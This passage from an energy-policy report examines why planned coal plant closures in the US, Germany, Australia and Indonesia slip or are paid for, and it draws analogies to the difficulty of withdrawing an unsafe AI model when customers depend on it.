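A closure study therefore depends on an accurate forecast. In 2023, PJM worked out what Baltimore needed, but by 2026 the region needed more and the transmission lines were still unfinished. The same could happen with AI, and faster, if people adopt a model more quickly than anyone can expand the substitutes.

Paying to keep a plant open also doesn't guarantee that it can supply power. PJM (2026) estimated that by August 2026 one of the Wagner units had no permitted running hours left, and asked the Energy Department to renew an emergency order letting the unit run beyond its limit.

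There may have been a quicker fix. In 2024 the Sierra Club commissioned an analysis of batteries combined with improvements to existing lines, which it said could help offset the need for Brandon Shores. Condon reports that PJM called the idea "technically non-viable as a standalone solution." That objection applies to batteries alone, which the Sierra Club hadn't quite proposed. A bill to have the state evaluate batteries at the site passed one chamber of Maryland's legislature and stalled in the other.

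### Paying an owner because nobody prepared

PJM found that Baltimore couldn't manage without the plants. Talen was the only company that could sell the city what it needed before 2029, and PJM couldn't order it to keep the plants running. A plant's owner has a stronger negotiating position when the grid is less prepared for the closure.

If FERC's trial staff had the cost right, Talen receives about $83 million a year more than it needs to run the plants. The fixed payments total $1.08 billion over six years, of which nearly $500 million is excess, according to the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026). The office argues that the last two years are the worst value. The staff's figure let Talen recover its remaining investment in the plants by May 2029. After that, the main cost would be fixed operation and maintenance, which the staff put at $67 million a year. A payment of $180 million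 would exceed that cost by about $113 million, so Talen would earn more from each year of delay than it had from each year of the original contract.

Talen doesn't build the power lines, so it can't easily cause the delay it profits from. The greater danger is that an owner elsewhere might follow its example, seeing that its plant is indispensable to one city and concluding that announcing a closure pays better than competing in the market. Must-run plants also escape the penalties that ordinary plants pay if they fail to run in an emergency. The People's Counsel quotes a FERC commissioner who wrote in 2020 that must-run contracts are "a product of market failure" and make markets fail further by hiding the high prices that would have attracted new plants.

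The rush also made the power lines expensive. PJM classed the first upgrades as an immediate need, which let it assign them to the local utility and its parent company, Exelon, without competitive bidding. About 18 months later, Exelon had doubled its cost estimate to more than $1.5 billion, according to the People's Counsel.

Talen has a fair defense. It gave far more notice than the rules required, and a plant owner isn't responsible for planning a region's power lines. If regulators paid such owners too little, some would close on schedule and leave the city short of power. FERC has also allowed owners in this position to recover sunk costs (money already spent on the plant). Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Contested Settlement Agreement and Rate Schedule* (2025) describes a January 2025 case involving another PJM generator. In Talen's case, FERC accepted a price above its staff's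 estimate because it judged that the settlement had other benefits.

Customers may also end up paying less than $180 million a year. PJM now counts the two plants in its capacity auctions and credits the revenue to the customers who pay for the contract. David Lapp, who heads the People's Counsel, told Condon that the credit could cover some or all of the cost. Customers also fund the credit, through the auction price, but it keeps them from paying twice for the same capacity.

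An AI provider could be in Talen's position if a regulator wanted a model withdrawn but hospitals needed six more months to replace it. The provider could set the price of those six months unless it had already agreed to one or handed over a copy of the model. A provider that expected to be paid well for an extension would have less reason to help its customers prepare to leave. Limiting the payment to the cost of running the model would remove that incentive.

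### A closure study for an AI model

Imagine a market where people send 100 units of AI work an hour. One provider handles 40 of them and its competitors handle the other 60. The first provider has to withdraw its model. If the competitors can take on 15 percent more work than they do now, they can absorb

60 × 0.15 = 9

of the 40 units, and 31 go unserved. To absorb all 40, the competitors would have needed about 67 percent spare capacity, which few companies would pay for in normal times.

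Suppose that 8 of the 40 units are critical uses, such as checking drug doses or screening emergency calls. The competitors' 9 available units could cover all 8, but only if someone has ranked the uses beforehand. If the competitors take requests as they come, each displaced request has a 9 in 40 chance of being served. On average, only 1.8 of the 8 critical units would be served, and less important uses would take the remaining capacity. Ranking the uses in advance would therefore protect another 6.2 units of critical work without adding servers.

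The result could easily change, though. At a busy hour, the competitors might have only 10 percent spare capacity, or 6 units, so 2 units of critical work would fail even with a perfect ranking. A competitor's model might also have the same fault. If that competitor handled 20 of the other 60 units, then 60 units would need a new provider. At the same rate as before, 12 of those would be critical, and the remaining companies could take only 6.

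Access to a substitute can be the bottleneck, as the power lines into Baltimore are. A hospital can't use a competitor's spare servers if it has no contract with that competitor. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026), by an employee of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, describes what a regulated institution has to do before it can even test a new model on its own data: vet the supplier, check security, sign data-handling agreements and set up access controls. It adds that many models are available only through providers with whom the institution has no relationship. If half the critical users in the example have no approved second provider, 4 units fail even though 9 units of capacity are free.

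The table shows each case, using the same invented figures.

| Situation | Work needing a new provider | Spare capacity | Critical work | Critical work unserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical uses go first | 40 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| No ranking | 40 | 9 | 8 | 6.2 |
| Busy hour, critical uses go first | 40 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| A competitor has the same fault, critical uses go first | 60 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Half the critical users have no approved second provider | 40 | 9 | 8 | 4 |

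Grid engineers rate a plant by the capacity it reliably delivers, and an AI study should rate substitute models the same way. A model can do well on general tests and badly on the job in question. Hudson's example is a model that leads on a broad knowledge test but may do worse at applying compliance rules to a document. If a substitute does a task acceptably only 80 percent of the time, and staff can spot and redo the failures, 10 units of its capacity count as about 8. If staff can't spot the failures, the substitute may count for nothing in critical work.

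The example is too pessimistic in some ways. Plenty of AI work can wait until the middle of the night, when servers are less busy. Competitors could also turn away some of their less important customers, though they might have to break contracts to do it. Withdrawing a model also leaves its servers intact, so if the fault is in the model alone, the provider could run an older and safer one on them or rent them to a competitor. Closing a coal plant takes its capacity off the grid, but most of an AI provider's capacity might be usable again within days, if a safe model exists to run on it and customers can work with that model.

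### The figures an AI study would need

Data on the range of possible substitutes are fairly good. Hudson's collection of published test results covered 288 models from 25 organizations in June 2026. Hudson sorted 452 public tests by the kind of work they measure and combined the results into scores for 38 areas of banking. A bank could use these scores to draw up a shortlist of substitutes, which is roughly what Hudson intended, but it would still have to test them on its own work. The collection also has gaps, such as the lack of any public test of managerial work. Even with many models to choose from, capacity may be limited, since many of them may run on the same cloud company's servers.

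The study needs each provider's share of the computing work at the busiest hour, broken down by what customers use it for. Market share is hard to interpret because analysts can estimate it from company revenue, surveys of business customers or traffic through services that resell several models, and these methods can give different answers. A provider with high prices might earn 40 percent of the revenue while doing 20 percent of the work. The number of requests can also mislead, because one request may be a short question and another may set an agent working for hours.

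An outage is the nearest thing to a trial closure of an AI system. Providers' public status pages show when a service failed and for how long, but not how many users switched to competitors or whether those competitors slowed down. A researcher could see both from the competitors' hourly traffic for the same day, if it were available. Even then, a short outage would be a weak test, because most people can wait a few hours. Outages can also reveal shared weak points. On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and Claude at the same time, so a customer who kept one as a fallback for the other could have lost both.

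Spare capacity is the hardest figure for outsiders to check, because only the provider can see how busy its servers are, and it has commercial reasons to keep that private. Adding up each customer's backup arrangements would not solve the problem. Ten hospitals may each have a contract with the same backup provider, which may have planned for only one of them to need it at a time, but in a withdrawal all ten would need it at once.

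Someone would also have to decide which uses are critical, using information from customers who all have a reason to call their own work essential. If customers with 20 of the 40 units claimed priority, each of the 8 units that really were critical would have a 9 in 20 chance of being served, so on average more than half of them would still fail. A regulator would need to set the criteria and check the claims before an emergency.

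No published study appears to combine these figures for a leading AI model. PJM can study a closure because plant owners have to give notice and the power-line companies help model the network. An AI regulator would need similar powers to collect figures from competing providers, and would have to collect them again every few months as usage grew.

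## Why planned coal closures slip or are reversed

Brandon Shores stayed open because PJM, the grid operator, found that Baltimore would run short of power without it. Other American coal plants have stayed open even though their grid operator had said it could manage without them, so shortages can explain only some of the missed closure dates.

Power plant owners report their closing dates to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics. According to the EIA's *U.S. coal-fired generating capacity retired in 2025* (2026), owners began 2025 planning to retire 8.5 gigawatts (GW; 1 GW is 1,000 MW) of coal capacity that year. They retired 2.6 GW, the least since 2010 and down from 13.7 GW in 2022. They postponed the closure of another 4.8 GW to a later year and cancelled the closure of the remaining 1.1 GW.

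The table lists the plants that the EIA names as having missed a 2025 date.

| Plant | Capacity (MW) | Why it stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| J.H. Campbell, Michigan | 1,331 | Emergency order |
| Brandon Shores, Maryland | 1,273 | Must-run contract until new power lines are ready |
| Schahfer 17 and 18, Indiana | 722 | Emergency order |
| Centralia 2, Washington | 670 | Emergency order; the owner now plans to convert it to gas |
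| South Oak Creek 7 and 8, Wisconsin | 616 | The owner postponed the closure |
| Craig 1, Colorado | 427 | Emergency order |
| Comanche 2, Colorado | 335 | The state regulator extended it |
| Culley 2, Indiana | 90 | Emergency order |

The emergency orders covered about 3.2 GW, a little over half of the 5.9 GW that was due to close and didn't. Even if every plant under an order would otherwise have closed on time, owners would still have kept open almost a third of the capacity they had planned to close that year.

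Owners planned to retire 6.4 GW in 2026, but 3.5 GW of that had been due to retire in 2025, according to the list in the EIA's *Retirement delays of U.S. electric generating capacity may continue in 2026* (2026). Campbell accounts for 1.3 GW of the delayed capacity and can't close in 2026 because the latest order keeping it open runs into February 2027.

*An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026), a brief for the Environmental Defense Fund, gives a lower figure for coal retirements in 2025, less than 1 GW, although it also uses EIA data. The two figures would roughly agree if the brief excluded the Intermountain plant in Utah, which makes up 1.8 GW of the EIA's total. By either count, coal retirements were very slow in 2025.

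### The reasons owners give

Planned closures can slip when replacements arrive late or break down. In Colorado, Xcel Energy's 750 MW Comanche 3 unit needed major repairs, and the state's utility regulator let the older Comanche 2 keep running through 2026, Utility Dive reports. Colorado Springs Utilities is asking for an exemption from a state law requiring it to close its Nixon plant by 2029. It blames a shortage of power lines and higher-than-expected renewable energy costs. It doesn't want a federal order and is trying to get the law changed locally.

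Taylor and Reolfi found that owners also cite forecast growth in electricity demand, worries about reliability, and the federal government's efforts to keep plants available as reasons for delaying or reversing closures. The EIA expects US electricity demand to grow by 25 to 50 percent between 2025 and 2050, mainly because of AI data centers and electric vehicles.

The government prominently cites data centers as a reason to keep coal plants open. President Trump's April 2025 executive order on grid reliability listed them as a cause of surging electricity demand. In December 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright defended keeping old plants open by citing the AI race. He said that if the plants had closed while the country built data centers and factories, blackouts would be "100 times more common," according to the Washington Examiner's *Energy Department delays another coal plant closure*.

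However, data centers are more of a concern for the late 2020s than for 2025. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-39*, the sixth emergency order for Campbell, quotes a forecast that their demand will keep accelerating in 2027 and beyond. It puts the latest yearly rise in the Midwestern grid's expected peak demand at 2.5 GW from all causes, about 2 percent of the grid's 2025 summer peak. Taylor and Reolfi note that it is unclear how many planned data centers will need the power their developers have requested. Some delays also have little to do with AI. Comanche 2, for example, stayed open partly because another unit broke.

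### J.H. Campbell: approved to close

Campbell is a three-unit coal plant on the shore of Lake Michigan, rated at about 1,420 MW. In 2021 its main owner, Consumers Energy, proposed to close it on May 31, 2025, 15 years before the end of its design life, because closing it looked cheaper than running it.

Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel (2026), describes two separate reviews of the plan in *Request for Intervention, Rehearing, and Stay*. The Michigan Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, examined the proposal for a year and approved it in June 2022 as part of a settlement that most parties supported. One electricity cooperative appealed against closing the largest unit and lost in 2023. Consumers also gave the regional grid operator, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), almost three and a half years' notice of the closure, though the rules required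 only 26 weeks. MISO studied the closure and found in March 2022 that it would not violate MISO's reliability standards.

Consumers also had a substitute. MISO counts capacity in credits, each worth one megawatt that it can reasonably expect a plant to deliver. Campbell was worth 1,346 credits. Consumers bought the Covert gas plant, worth 1,114, and planned to add 250 credits of solar power and 94 of reduced demand by mid-2025. Together these come to

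1,114 + 250 + 94 = 1,458 credits,

so Michigan would have had slightly more reliable capacity after the closure than before it. Consumers also agreed to keep two gas and oil units, worth 784 credits, that it had meant to retire in 2023. It expected the whole plan to save customers nearly $600 million.

Covert was already supplying PJM, the neighboring grid, when Consumers moved it to MISO. The move gave Michigan a replacement but added no capacity across the two regions combined, and PJM has since run short. This doesn't make Michigan's plan unsound, but when one region takes a substitute from another, the first region's accounts overstate the substitute's value to the country.

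On May 23, 2025, eight days before the closing date, the Energy Department ordered that the Campbell plant stay available. By then Consumers had cancelled more than $160 million of maintenance, cut back its coal purchases and made plans to move the workers to other jobs. According to legal filings that Utility Dive cites, the plant had trouble producing power reliably that summer.

The order could last only 90 days. The department renewed it in August and November 2025, and in February, May and August 2026. Consumers put the net cost at $180 million through March 2026, or about $575,000 a day.

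### The argument over the emergency

The department's case begins with warnings from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets US reliability standards. In May 2025 NERC rated MISO at elevated risk of running short of electricity if demand was high or plants produced less than usual. Michigan had lost about 2,700 MW of coal capacity since 2020, and its Palisades nuclear plant had closed in 2022. In January 2026 NERC rated the region at high risk of energy shortfalls over the next five years, as data centers added demand and older plants closed.

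Events partly supported the department's case. POWER (2026), a trade magazine that logs the orders, counts MISO grid alerts on at least 40 of 69 days in summer 2025. During a severe winter storm in January 2026, MISO declared an energy emergency and used special procedures to get more generation.

Wright's best argument is that closing a coal plant is hard to undo. Workers leave, permits and coal contracts lapse, and once the owner starts taking the plant apart, restarting it could cost as much as dismantling it. New gas turbines can take up to seven years to arrive. If MISO is likely to run short of power in 2027, it makes sense to keep a working plant until then, even if nobody needs it this month.

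Nessel and the Michigan commission reply that the planners had already dealt with these risks. Even without Campbell, Consumers expected a surplus of 35 credits over its requirement in the planning year that began in June 2025, 484 the next year and 851 by 2028. The requirement already includes a reserve margin meant to limit shortages to one day in ten years. MISO's independent market monitor also found an error in one of NERC's long-term assessments, and NERC's corrected assessment lowered its estimate of the region's risk.

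Critics also doubt that fear of a shortage is the real motive. While warning of one, the administration slowed approvals of wind and solar projects and stopped work on some that were largely built. Wright told a coal industry council in January 2026 that "the goal is to stop the political closure of coal plants," according to the New York Times, as quoted by Utility Dive. That sounds like a policy on who should decide whether coal plants close, and it would apply whether or not a region was short of power.

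The critics have the better case for the summer of 2025, though a surplus of 35 credits is thin. The later years are harder to judge. POWER reports that a survey by MISO and its member states projected a regional deficit of 1.4 GW in 2027 and 8.2 GW in 2030. Both sides' figures may be right, because Consumers Energy can have enough capacity for its own customers while the 15-state region runs short.

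The plant's output doesn't settle the matter. The department points out that Campbell generated 1.43 million megawatt-hours from January to May 2026. Over those 151 days, that is an average of

1,431,336 ÷ (151 × 24) ≈ 395 MW,

or 28 percent of its rated capacity. A plant can be valuable on a grid if it runs rarely but at the right times. But the department told MISO to run Campbell by "economic dispatch", which means using the cheapest available plants first, so much of this output may have replaced power from somewhat dearer plants that were ready to run. Earlier emergency orders for closing plants had mostly let them run only when the grid needed them.

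In the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026), Wright says that keeping plants like Campbell open has prevented blackouts and "likely saved lives." Environmental groups say there is no evidence that Campbell has been needed to avoid an outage. To find out, someone would have to subtract Campbell's output from MISO's spare capacity during the tightest hours of the January storm, and neither statement gives that figure.

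### The court ruling and the seventh order

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and a group of environmental organizations challenged the first order in court. On September 11, 2026, three judges unanimously ruled against the department. *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running* (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026) calls the ruling the first blow to the series of coal orders.

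In *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled on what kind of emergency section 202(c) covers, without needing to decide how much power the Midwest will need in 2030. It held that the section applies when a lack of electricity creates a risk of substantial harm and that risk calls for immediate action by the department in particular. States normally decide which plants to build and close. If a state and its utilities can deal with a risk through ordinary planning, the department can't use its emergency power to overrule them.

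Judge Pillard, who wrote the opinion, based this partly on the order of the law's provisions. Section 202(a) helps utilities coordinate voluntarily, and Section 202(b) lets a state or utility ask federal regulators to order a connection or a sale of power. The emergency power comes after both, which suggested to the court that Congress meant it as a last resort. Howland (2026) reports in *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep* that the court also warned that the department's reading "invites frequent federal interventions" that could unsettle the energy market.

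The ruling came more than a year after the order it struck down had expired, when the sixth order was already in force. The department asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on November 13 it issued a seventh order, which runs from November 15 to February 12, 2027. If that order runs its full term, Campbell will have operated for more than 20 months past its closing date.

Daly (2026), in *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay*, describes this as defiance. The department says it disagrees with the ruling. It may have a technical defense, because a federal appeals court's decision normally doesn't take formal effect until the court has dealt with any request for rehearing. But the department is repeating an action that three judges have found unlawful. Consumers has complied with every order and says it has spent more than $300 million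 keeping the plant open (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order*).

### A broken unit in Colorado and an idle one in Florida

The owners of Craig Station in Colorado had planned since 2016 to close Unit 1 at the end of 2025. On December 19 a valve failed and the unit stopped working. On December 30 the department ordered the owners to keep it available. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, called the plant "broken and not needed." The order meant the owners had to repair the unit, which was ready to run again on January 20.

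Two of the owners, Tri-State and Platte River Power Authority, asked the Department of Energy to reconsider the order. Utility Dive describes them as the first utilities to formally oppose one of these orders. They argued that the department had not shown a real shortage and that the order was a poor way to get dependable power. Tri-State expects a renewal every 90 days for as long as the current administration lasts, and so far it has been right. The department's *Trump Administration Mitigates Blackout Risks by Keeping Colorado Coal Plant Online* (2026) says the latest order lasts until December 25, 2026, and cites the risk of outages in unusual weather.

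A plant that is ordered to stay open may still not run, because its old equipment is unreliable or its power isn't needed. The US Department of Energy stopped six power plants from retiring in 2025. *How much electricity are 202(c) power plants producing?* (Howland, 2026) found that two of them generated nothing in the first quarter of 2026 and that a third was offline for repairs by June. The head of the company that owns the Centralia plant in Washington State said the plant was unlikely to run in the spring because the state had plenty of hydropower.

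Florida shows how a brief emergency measure can turn into a longer one. During the January storm, the Department of Energy issued orders to help the Orlando Utilities Commission meet demand, including a one-week order that let its units run at full output. Unit 1 of the commission's Stanton plant generated 66,230 megawatt-hours between January 31 and February 6, an average of about 394 MW. The commission still planned to put the unit into a long shutdown in June. The department blocked the shutdown with an emergency order, and on November 30 it issued another, which lasts until February 28, 2027, according to its *Energy Secretary Prevents Shutdown of Coal-Fired Power Generation in Florida* (2026). Energy Secretary Wright justified the latest order partly by what the unit had done in the storm. That is a fair reason to have the unit ready for the winter, but it doesn't explain why the unit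 had to stay available in June.

### Delays that met a real shortage

Nessel writes that before 2025 the department had used section 202(c) only three times to delay a plant's closure. Each time, a public body or grid operator had asked for help and could identify where the power would fail.

In 2005 the owner of a coal plant in Alexandria, Virginia, learned that the plant broke air pollution limits and decided within days to shut it. Because the plant supplied downtown Washington, the US Department of Energy had a national laboratory assess the risk to the power supply. The department then ordered the plant to stay ready but to run only when one or both of the main power lines into the area were out of service.

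In 2017 an environmental order required an Oklahoma utility to close one unit, but lightning had disabled a second and floods had delayed construction of a third. The U.S. Department of Energy let the first unit operate for 90 days or until one of the others was working, and only to support the grid's voltage.

That same year, PJM and the utility Dominion asked to keep two units running at Yorktown, Virginia, until a new power line was ready. The line was late, so the department renewed its order several times. The units could run only when PJM called on them after using its other options. They closed in 2019, after the line went into service. Yorktown shows that repeated renewals are not always a sign of abuse.

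PJM's support for another recent order is harder to classify. PJM had cleared two oil and gas units at Eddystone, Pennsylvania, to close in May 2025, but it backed the department's order to keep them open because it was worried about a growing gap between supply and demand. A grid operator can reasonably change its mind when its forecast changes. But according to Nessel, MISO's clearance of Campbell still stood when she challenged the fifth order in June 2026.

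#### Germany in 2022

Germany brought coal units back because Russia sharply cut its gas deliveries in the summer of 2022 and gas became very expensive. In July, parliament passed a law that let coal plants held in reserve sell electricity again. The first hard-coal plant returned in August, and several units that burn lignite, a soft and especially polluting coal, followed in October. The government also let the energy company RWE run two lignite units until March 2024 instead of closing them at the end of 2022.

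Germany used more coal for a while but kept its plan to phase it out. The government extended the lignite units' permission to run for a second winter, then let it lapse at the end of March 2024, after gas supplies had recovered. Around that date, owners closed 15 coal units totalling about 4.4 GW. In the agreement on the two delayed units, RWE had also promised to stop burning coal in 2030, eight years before the legal deadline.

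Germany's permission to run coal plants was easier to withdraw because the shortage had a cause that could end and because the permission expired unless the government extended it. Cheaper gas also made withdrawal easier politically, so Germany doesn't show what a government would do if a shortage lasted ten years.

#### Eraring in Australia

Eraring, north of Sydney, is Australia's largest power station, with 2,880 MW of coal capacity. In February 2022 its owner, Origin Energy, brought the plant's closing date forward from 2032 to August 2025, as cheap wind and solar power cut into its income. The state of New South Wales then found that new power lines, storage and renewable projects were running late. In 2024 Origin and the state agreed to keep the plant open until August 2027. In January 2026 Origin delayed the closure again, to April 2029.

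Both delays responded to a plausible risk. The worry was at first a shortage of power, and later also a shortage of equipment to keep the grid's voltage and frequency steady, which large coal units do as they spin. But Origin has now restored about half of the time it had cut from the plant's life. The 2024 agreement allowed the plant to run until April 2029 at the latest, and Origin has extended its life to that date. Setting a latest closing date can limit a delay, but it can also lead everyone to plan for that date.

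### How a short exception becomes the policy

The reason for an exception affects how long it lasts. At Yorktown the reason was an unfinished power line, so it ended when workers finished the line. At Campbell the department's reason is a forecast that demand will outgrow supply over several years. That forecast is about as true in November as it was in August, so the department still has the same justification when each 90-day order expires.

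The official who has to decide on a renewal also compares a small, certain cost with a large, uncertain one. At $600,000 a day, the environmental groups' estimate for Campbell, 90 more days cost $54 million. Customers across much of the Midwest share that cost, so it adds little to any one bill. Suppose a serious blackout would cost $5 billion. Renewal then pays if it lowers the chance of a blackout in those 90 days by more than

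$54 million ÷ $5 billion ≈ 1.1 percentage points.

That might be true in a cold January but is much less likely in a mild April, and the department would have to redo the calculation each season to know. But if it let Campbell close and the lights went out, people would blame Wright, whether or not the plant could have helped, whereas renewing an unneeded order leaves no event to point to afterward. The sum above also leaves out the harm from pollution.

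Delay can also slow the replacement. Xcel plans to connect new solar, storage and gas capacity in Minnesota through the grid connections of the coal units it is retiring. Pete Wyckoff, a state energy official, told Utility Dive that keeping the coal units open indefinitely would threaten those investments. If investors expect every closing date to move, they have less reason to build replacement capacity on time, and the next grid study will find a larger shortage. When Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash, its customers didn't hurry to switch, and power companies may respond similarly to a movable date.

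A government could delay an AI withdrawal the way the department delayed Campbell's closure. Suppose a regulator orders a company to withdraw an unsafe model, and the government suspends the order for 90 days because hospitals aren't ready. If the suspension ends when a named substitute passes the hospitals' tests, the case resembles Yorktown. If the government keeps the model running because the economy depends on AI, or because rival countries have similar models, that reason will still hold after 90 days, and the dependence will probably have grown. Opponents could go to court, but the Campbell ruling came almost 16 months after the first order, and the plant is still open.

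## Who pays when an investment is closed early

Consumers Energy tried to close its J.H. Campbell coal plant because it expected to save money, and customers have been paying for the delay. Other owners fight to keep their plants open, often because they haven't yet recovered what they spent on them. A plant that closes before then becomes a stranded asset, an investment that loses its value before it has paid for itself. Somebody has to take that loss, and whoever expects to take it has a reason to oppose the closure.

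### A plant with $600 million left to recover

Suppose a coal plant has ten years left to run, and its owner still has $600 million of the construction cost to recover. In much of the United States, a regulator sets a utility's prices so that customers repay such an investment gradually, with a return on the part still outstanding. Say they repay $60 million a year and the return is 8 percent. In the first year they pay

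$60 million + (8% × $600 million) = $108 million.

The payment shrinks as the balance does. Over ten years, customers repay the $600 million and pay another $264 million in returns, or $864 million altogether.

Suppose the plant costs $150 million a year to run, and a replacement could supply the same power for $110 million a year, including the cost of building it. Closing the plant would save $40 million a year, or $400 million over the decade. The owner spent the $600 million long ago, and society can't get it back by burning more coal. It therefore doesn't change the saving, but it greatly affects who gains and who loses from the closure.

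If the regulator makes the owner write off the balance, shareholders lose $600 million and customers stop paying for the old plant. The owner then has a strong motive to block a closure that would save its customers money. If the regulator lets the owner keep collecting, shareholders lose nothing, and customers spend ten years paying for a plant that no longer runs. Customers still end up $400 million better off, since they would have owed the $864 million anyway, but most politicians would be reluctant to explain that charge. The state could also pay the owner $600 million, which would shift the loss to taxpayers.

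Owners that sell power in a competitive market, as Talen does, normally have no such claim on customers. Their shareholders take the loss unless the grid can't run reliably without the plant.

### Replacing the debt with cheaper bonds

Securitization reduces how much customers pay. A state law creates a separate charge on every electricity bill, and a new company sells bonds backed by that charge and gives the money to the plant's owner. Customers can't avoid the charge, and the regulator raises it if electricity sales fall. Bond buyers therefore take very little risk and accept a lower interest rate. If the bonds pay 5 percent over the same ten years, customers pay $165 million in interest instead of $264 million in returns, saving them $99 million before fees.

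The table shows, in millions of dollars, what each group pays or loses on the old plant after it closes. It excludes the interest a government would pay if it borrowed the money.

| Arrangement | Shareholders lose | Customers pay | Taxpayers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner writes off the balance | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Customers keep paying as before | 0 | 864 | 0 |
| Customers repay cheaper bonds | 0 | 765 | 0 |
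| The state compensates the owner | 0 | 0 | 600 |

The owner also gains, because it receives $600 million at closure instead of waiting ten years and hoping that later regulators keep allowing the charge. If it puts that money into the replacement, it can earn 8 percent again on a new plant with a long life ahead. A company that would have fought the closure may then ask for it. In 2020, New Mexico's regulator approved up to $361 million of these bonds for the San Juan coal plant, which closed in 2022. An owner with nothing new to build has less reason to favor such bonds, because it gives up $264 million in returns.

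Customers have reasons to be wary of refinancing. They repay the whole balance, even if the owner should have known not to build or upgrade the plant. A long repayment period can also hide the cost. If the bonds run for 20 years, the first year's payment falls from $108 million to $60 million, but the total rises to $915 million, more than customers would have paid without refinancing.

### Germany paid in two ways

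Germany's 2020 coal law requires coal power to end by 2038. For hard coal, the government held auctions in which owners named the payment they wanted for giving up coal. The regulator chose among the bids by price and by the emissions each closure would avoid. In the first auction, in September 2020, it accepted bids covering 4,788 MW for about €317 million, an average of about €66,000 per megawatt, against a maximum of €165,000.

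*Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024) describes a plan of annual auctions until 2026, followed by compulsory closures without compensation from 2027 to 2038. Owners therefore had to compete with one another, and those who held out for more money risked having to close without compensation.

The German government didn't think an auction would work for lignite. Lignite contains too little energy to be worth moving far, so each plant depends on a nearby mine, and closing one affects the other. Two companies, RWE and LEAG, controlled 90 percent of the capacity, so an auction would have had little competition. The government negotiated with them instead and agreed to pay RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG €1.75 billion.

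European Union law restricts government aid to companies, so the Commission had to review both payments. In March 2021 it opened an investigation into whether they were too high. Germany had based them largely on the profits the companies would lose, and the Commission doubted that the plants would have run for another 48 to 70 years without the law. Germany had also used fuel and carbon price projections from 2018, before a rise in the carbon price made lignite less profitable. It had supplied data on individual installations for only two units and had not shown how the result would change under other assumptions.

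The amount an owner can claim depends heavily on how long the plant is assumed to have stayed open. If a plant earns €100 million a year and future profits are discounted at 7.5 percent a year, the rate Germany used, ten years of profit are worth about €690 million today and 50 years are worth about €1.3 billion. An owner can therefore nearly double its claim by assuming the longer lifetime, and nobody can check that assumption once the plant has closed.

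The Commission approved RWE's payment in December 2023. The sum was still €2.6 billion, even though RWE had agreed in the meantime to finish eight years early. RWE's *European Commission approves compensation for early phase-out of coal* (2023) says the government will pay in installments by 2030. When the payment was approved, RWE had already shut five units without having received any of the money. A government can therefore close a plant first and pay later, at least if the owner trusts it to pay.

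LEAG waited longer for its payment. The Commission cleared it on November 18, 2025, almost five years after Germany first submitted the plan and only after the German parliament had approved changes, according to Energie-Chronik's *Agreement on ending lignite-fired power generation can finally come into force* (2025). Under the new terms, LEAG first receives money for fixed costs, such as supporting its workers and restoring its mines. A formula will determine the lost profits only when the plants close, between 2028 and 2038, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*. LEAG should get less if coal has become unprofitable by then. Germany's economy ministry put the fixed costs at about €1.2 billion and the lost profits at about €550 million.

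### Indonesia cancelled its test case

Cirebon-1, a 660 MW plant in West Java, opened in 2012 with a 30-year contract to sell its power, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Indonesia's coal plant closure U-turn sows energy transition doubts* (2026). In November 2022 the Asian Development Bank, the plant's owners and the state utility agreed to explore closing it early. The bank would refinance the plant with roughly $250 million to $300 million of cheaper loans, so that the owners could earn their expected return in fewer years. This is close to securitization, except that the loans come from a development bank.

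The project became the flagship of a $20 billion international deal to help Indonesia give up coal. *Indonesia coal plant closure U-turn sows energy transition doubts* (Gorbiano, 2026) reports that the plan was to close the plant in early 2035. The bank hoped to settle the terms in 2024 but missed that target, according to *ADB moves back funding timeline for first coal plant shutdown* (The Jakarta Post, 2024).

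On December 5, 2025, Indonesia's chief economic minister, Airlangga Hartarto, confirmed that the government had cancelled the plan. He said Cirebon-1 had many years of operation left and used relatively clean technology, and that Indonesia would propose an older plant in Java instead (Purba, 2025, *Airlangga confirms Cirebon-1 early retirement canceled, ADB funds to be shifted*). An older plant should be cheaper to buy out because it has fewer years of income left, but closing it early prevents less pollution for the same reason.

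Much of the international money has also been slow to arrive. The Jakarta Post's *Canceled Cirebon-1 shutdown raises questions for JETP* (2025) reports that $5.5 billion to $6.2 billion meant for coal retirement, solar power and similar projects was still in progress, partly because the state utility had published its ten-year plan late.

The deal's effect is hard to estimate because people disagree about how long the plant would otherwise run. Its contract ends in 2042, and Euromoney's *ADB* notes that a plant of this age would normally get a new one for another 10 or 20 years. But *ADB ETM Pilot Withdrawn*, a statement by the NGO Forum on ADB, a group of campaigners who follow the bank's work, says the plant will now run to the end of its technical life, which it puts at 2035. On these figures, closing the plant in 2035 could have shortened its life by between 0 and 27 years.

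### Does compensation buy closure or reward delay?

Supporters of compensation argue that owners of profitable plants won't close them voluntarily and will use every legal and political means to resist. In LEAG's case, the Commission accepted part of this argument. It found that the plants were still profitable and that no alternative would have produced such a predictable phase-out with the owners' agreement. Germany had considered ordering closures in 2020 without payment and decided that this would interfere more strongly with the owners' property rights. Some of the costs are also easy to verify and fall on people who didn't choose to build the plants, such as miners who lose their jobs.

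Critics reply that governments pay for profits that would never have existed. Carbon prices were already making coal less profitable, and Germany told the Commission that it couldn't calculate what it was paying per metric ton of carbon dioxide avoided. RWE later agreed to move its final closures from 2038 to 2030 without a larger payment, which suggests that those last eight years had become worth much less to it. But Germany also let RWE run two units longer during the energy crisis, when power prices were high, so the agreement isn't clear proof that the original payment was excessive.

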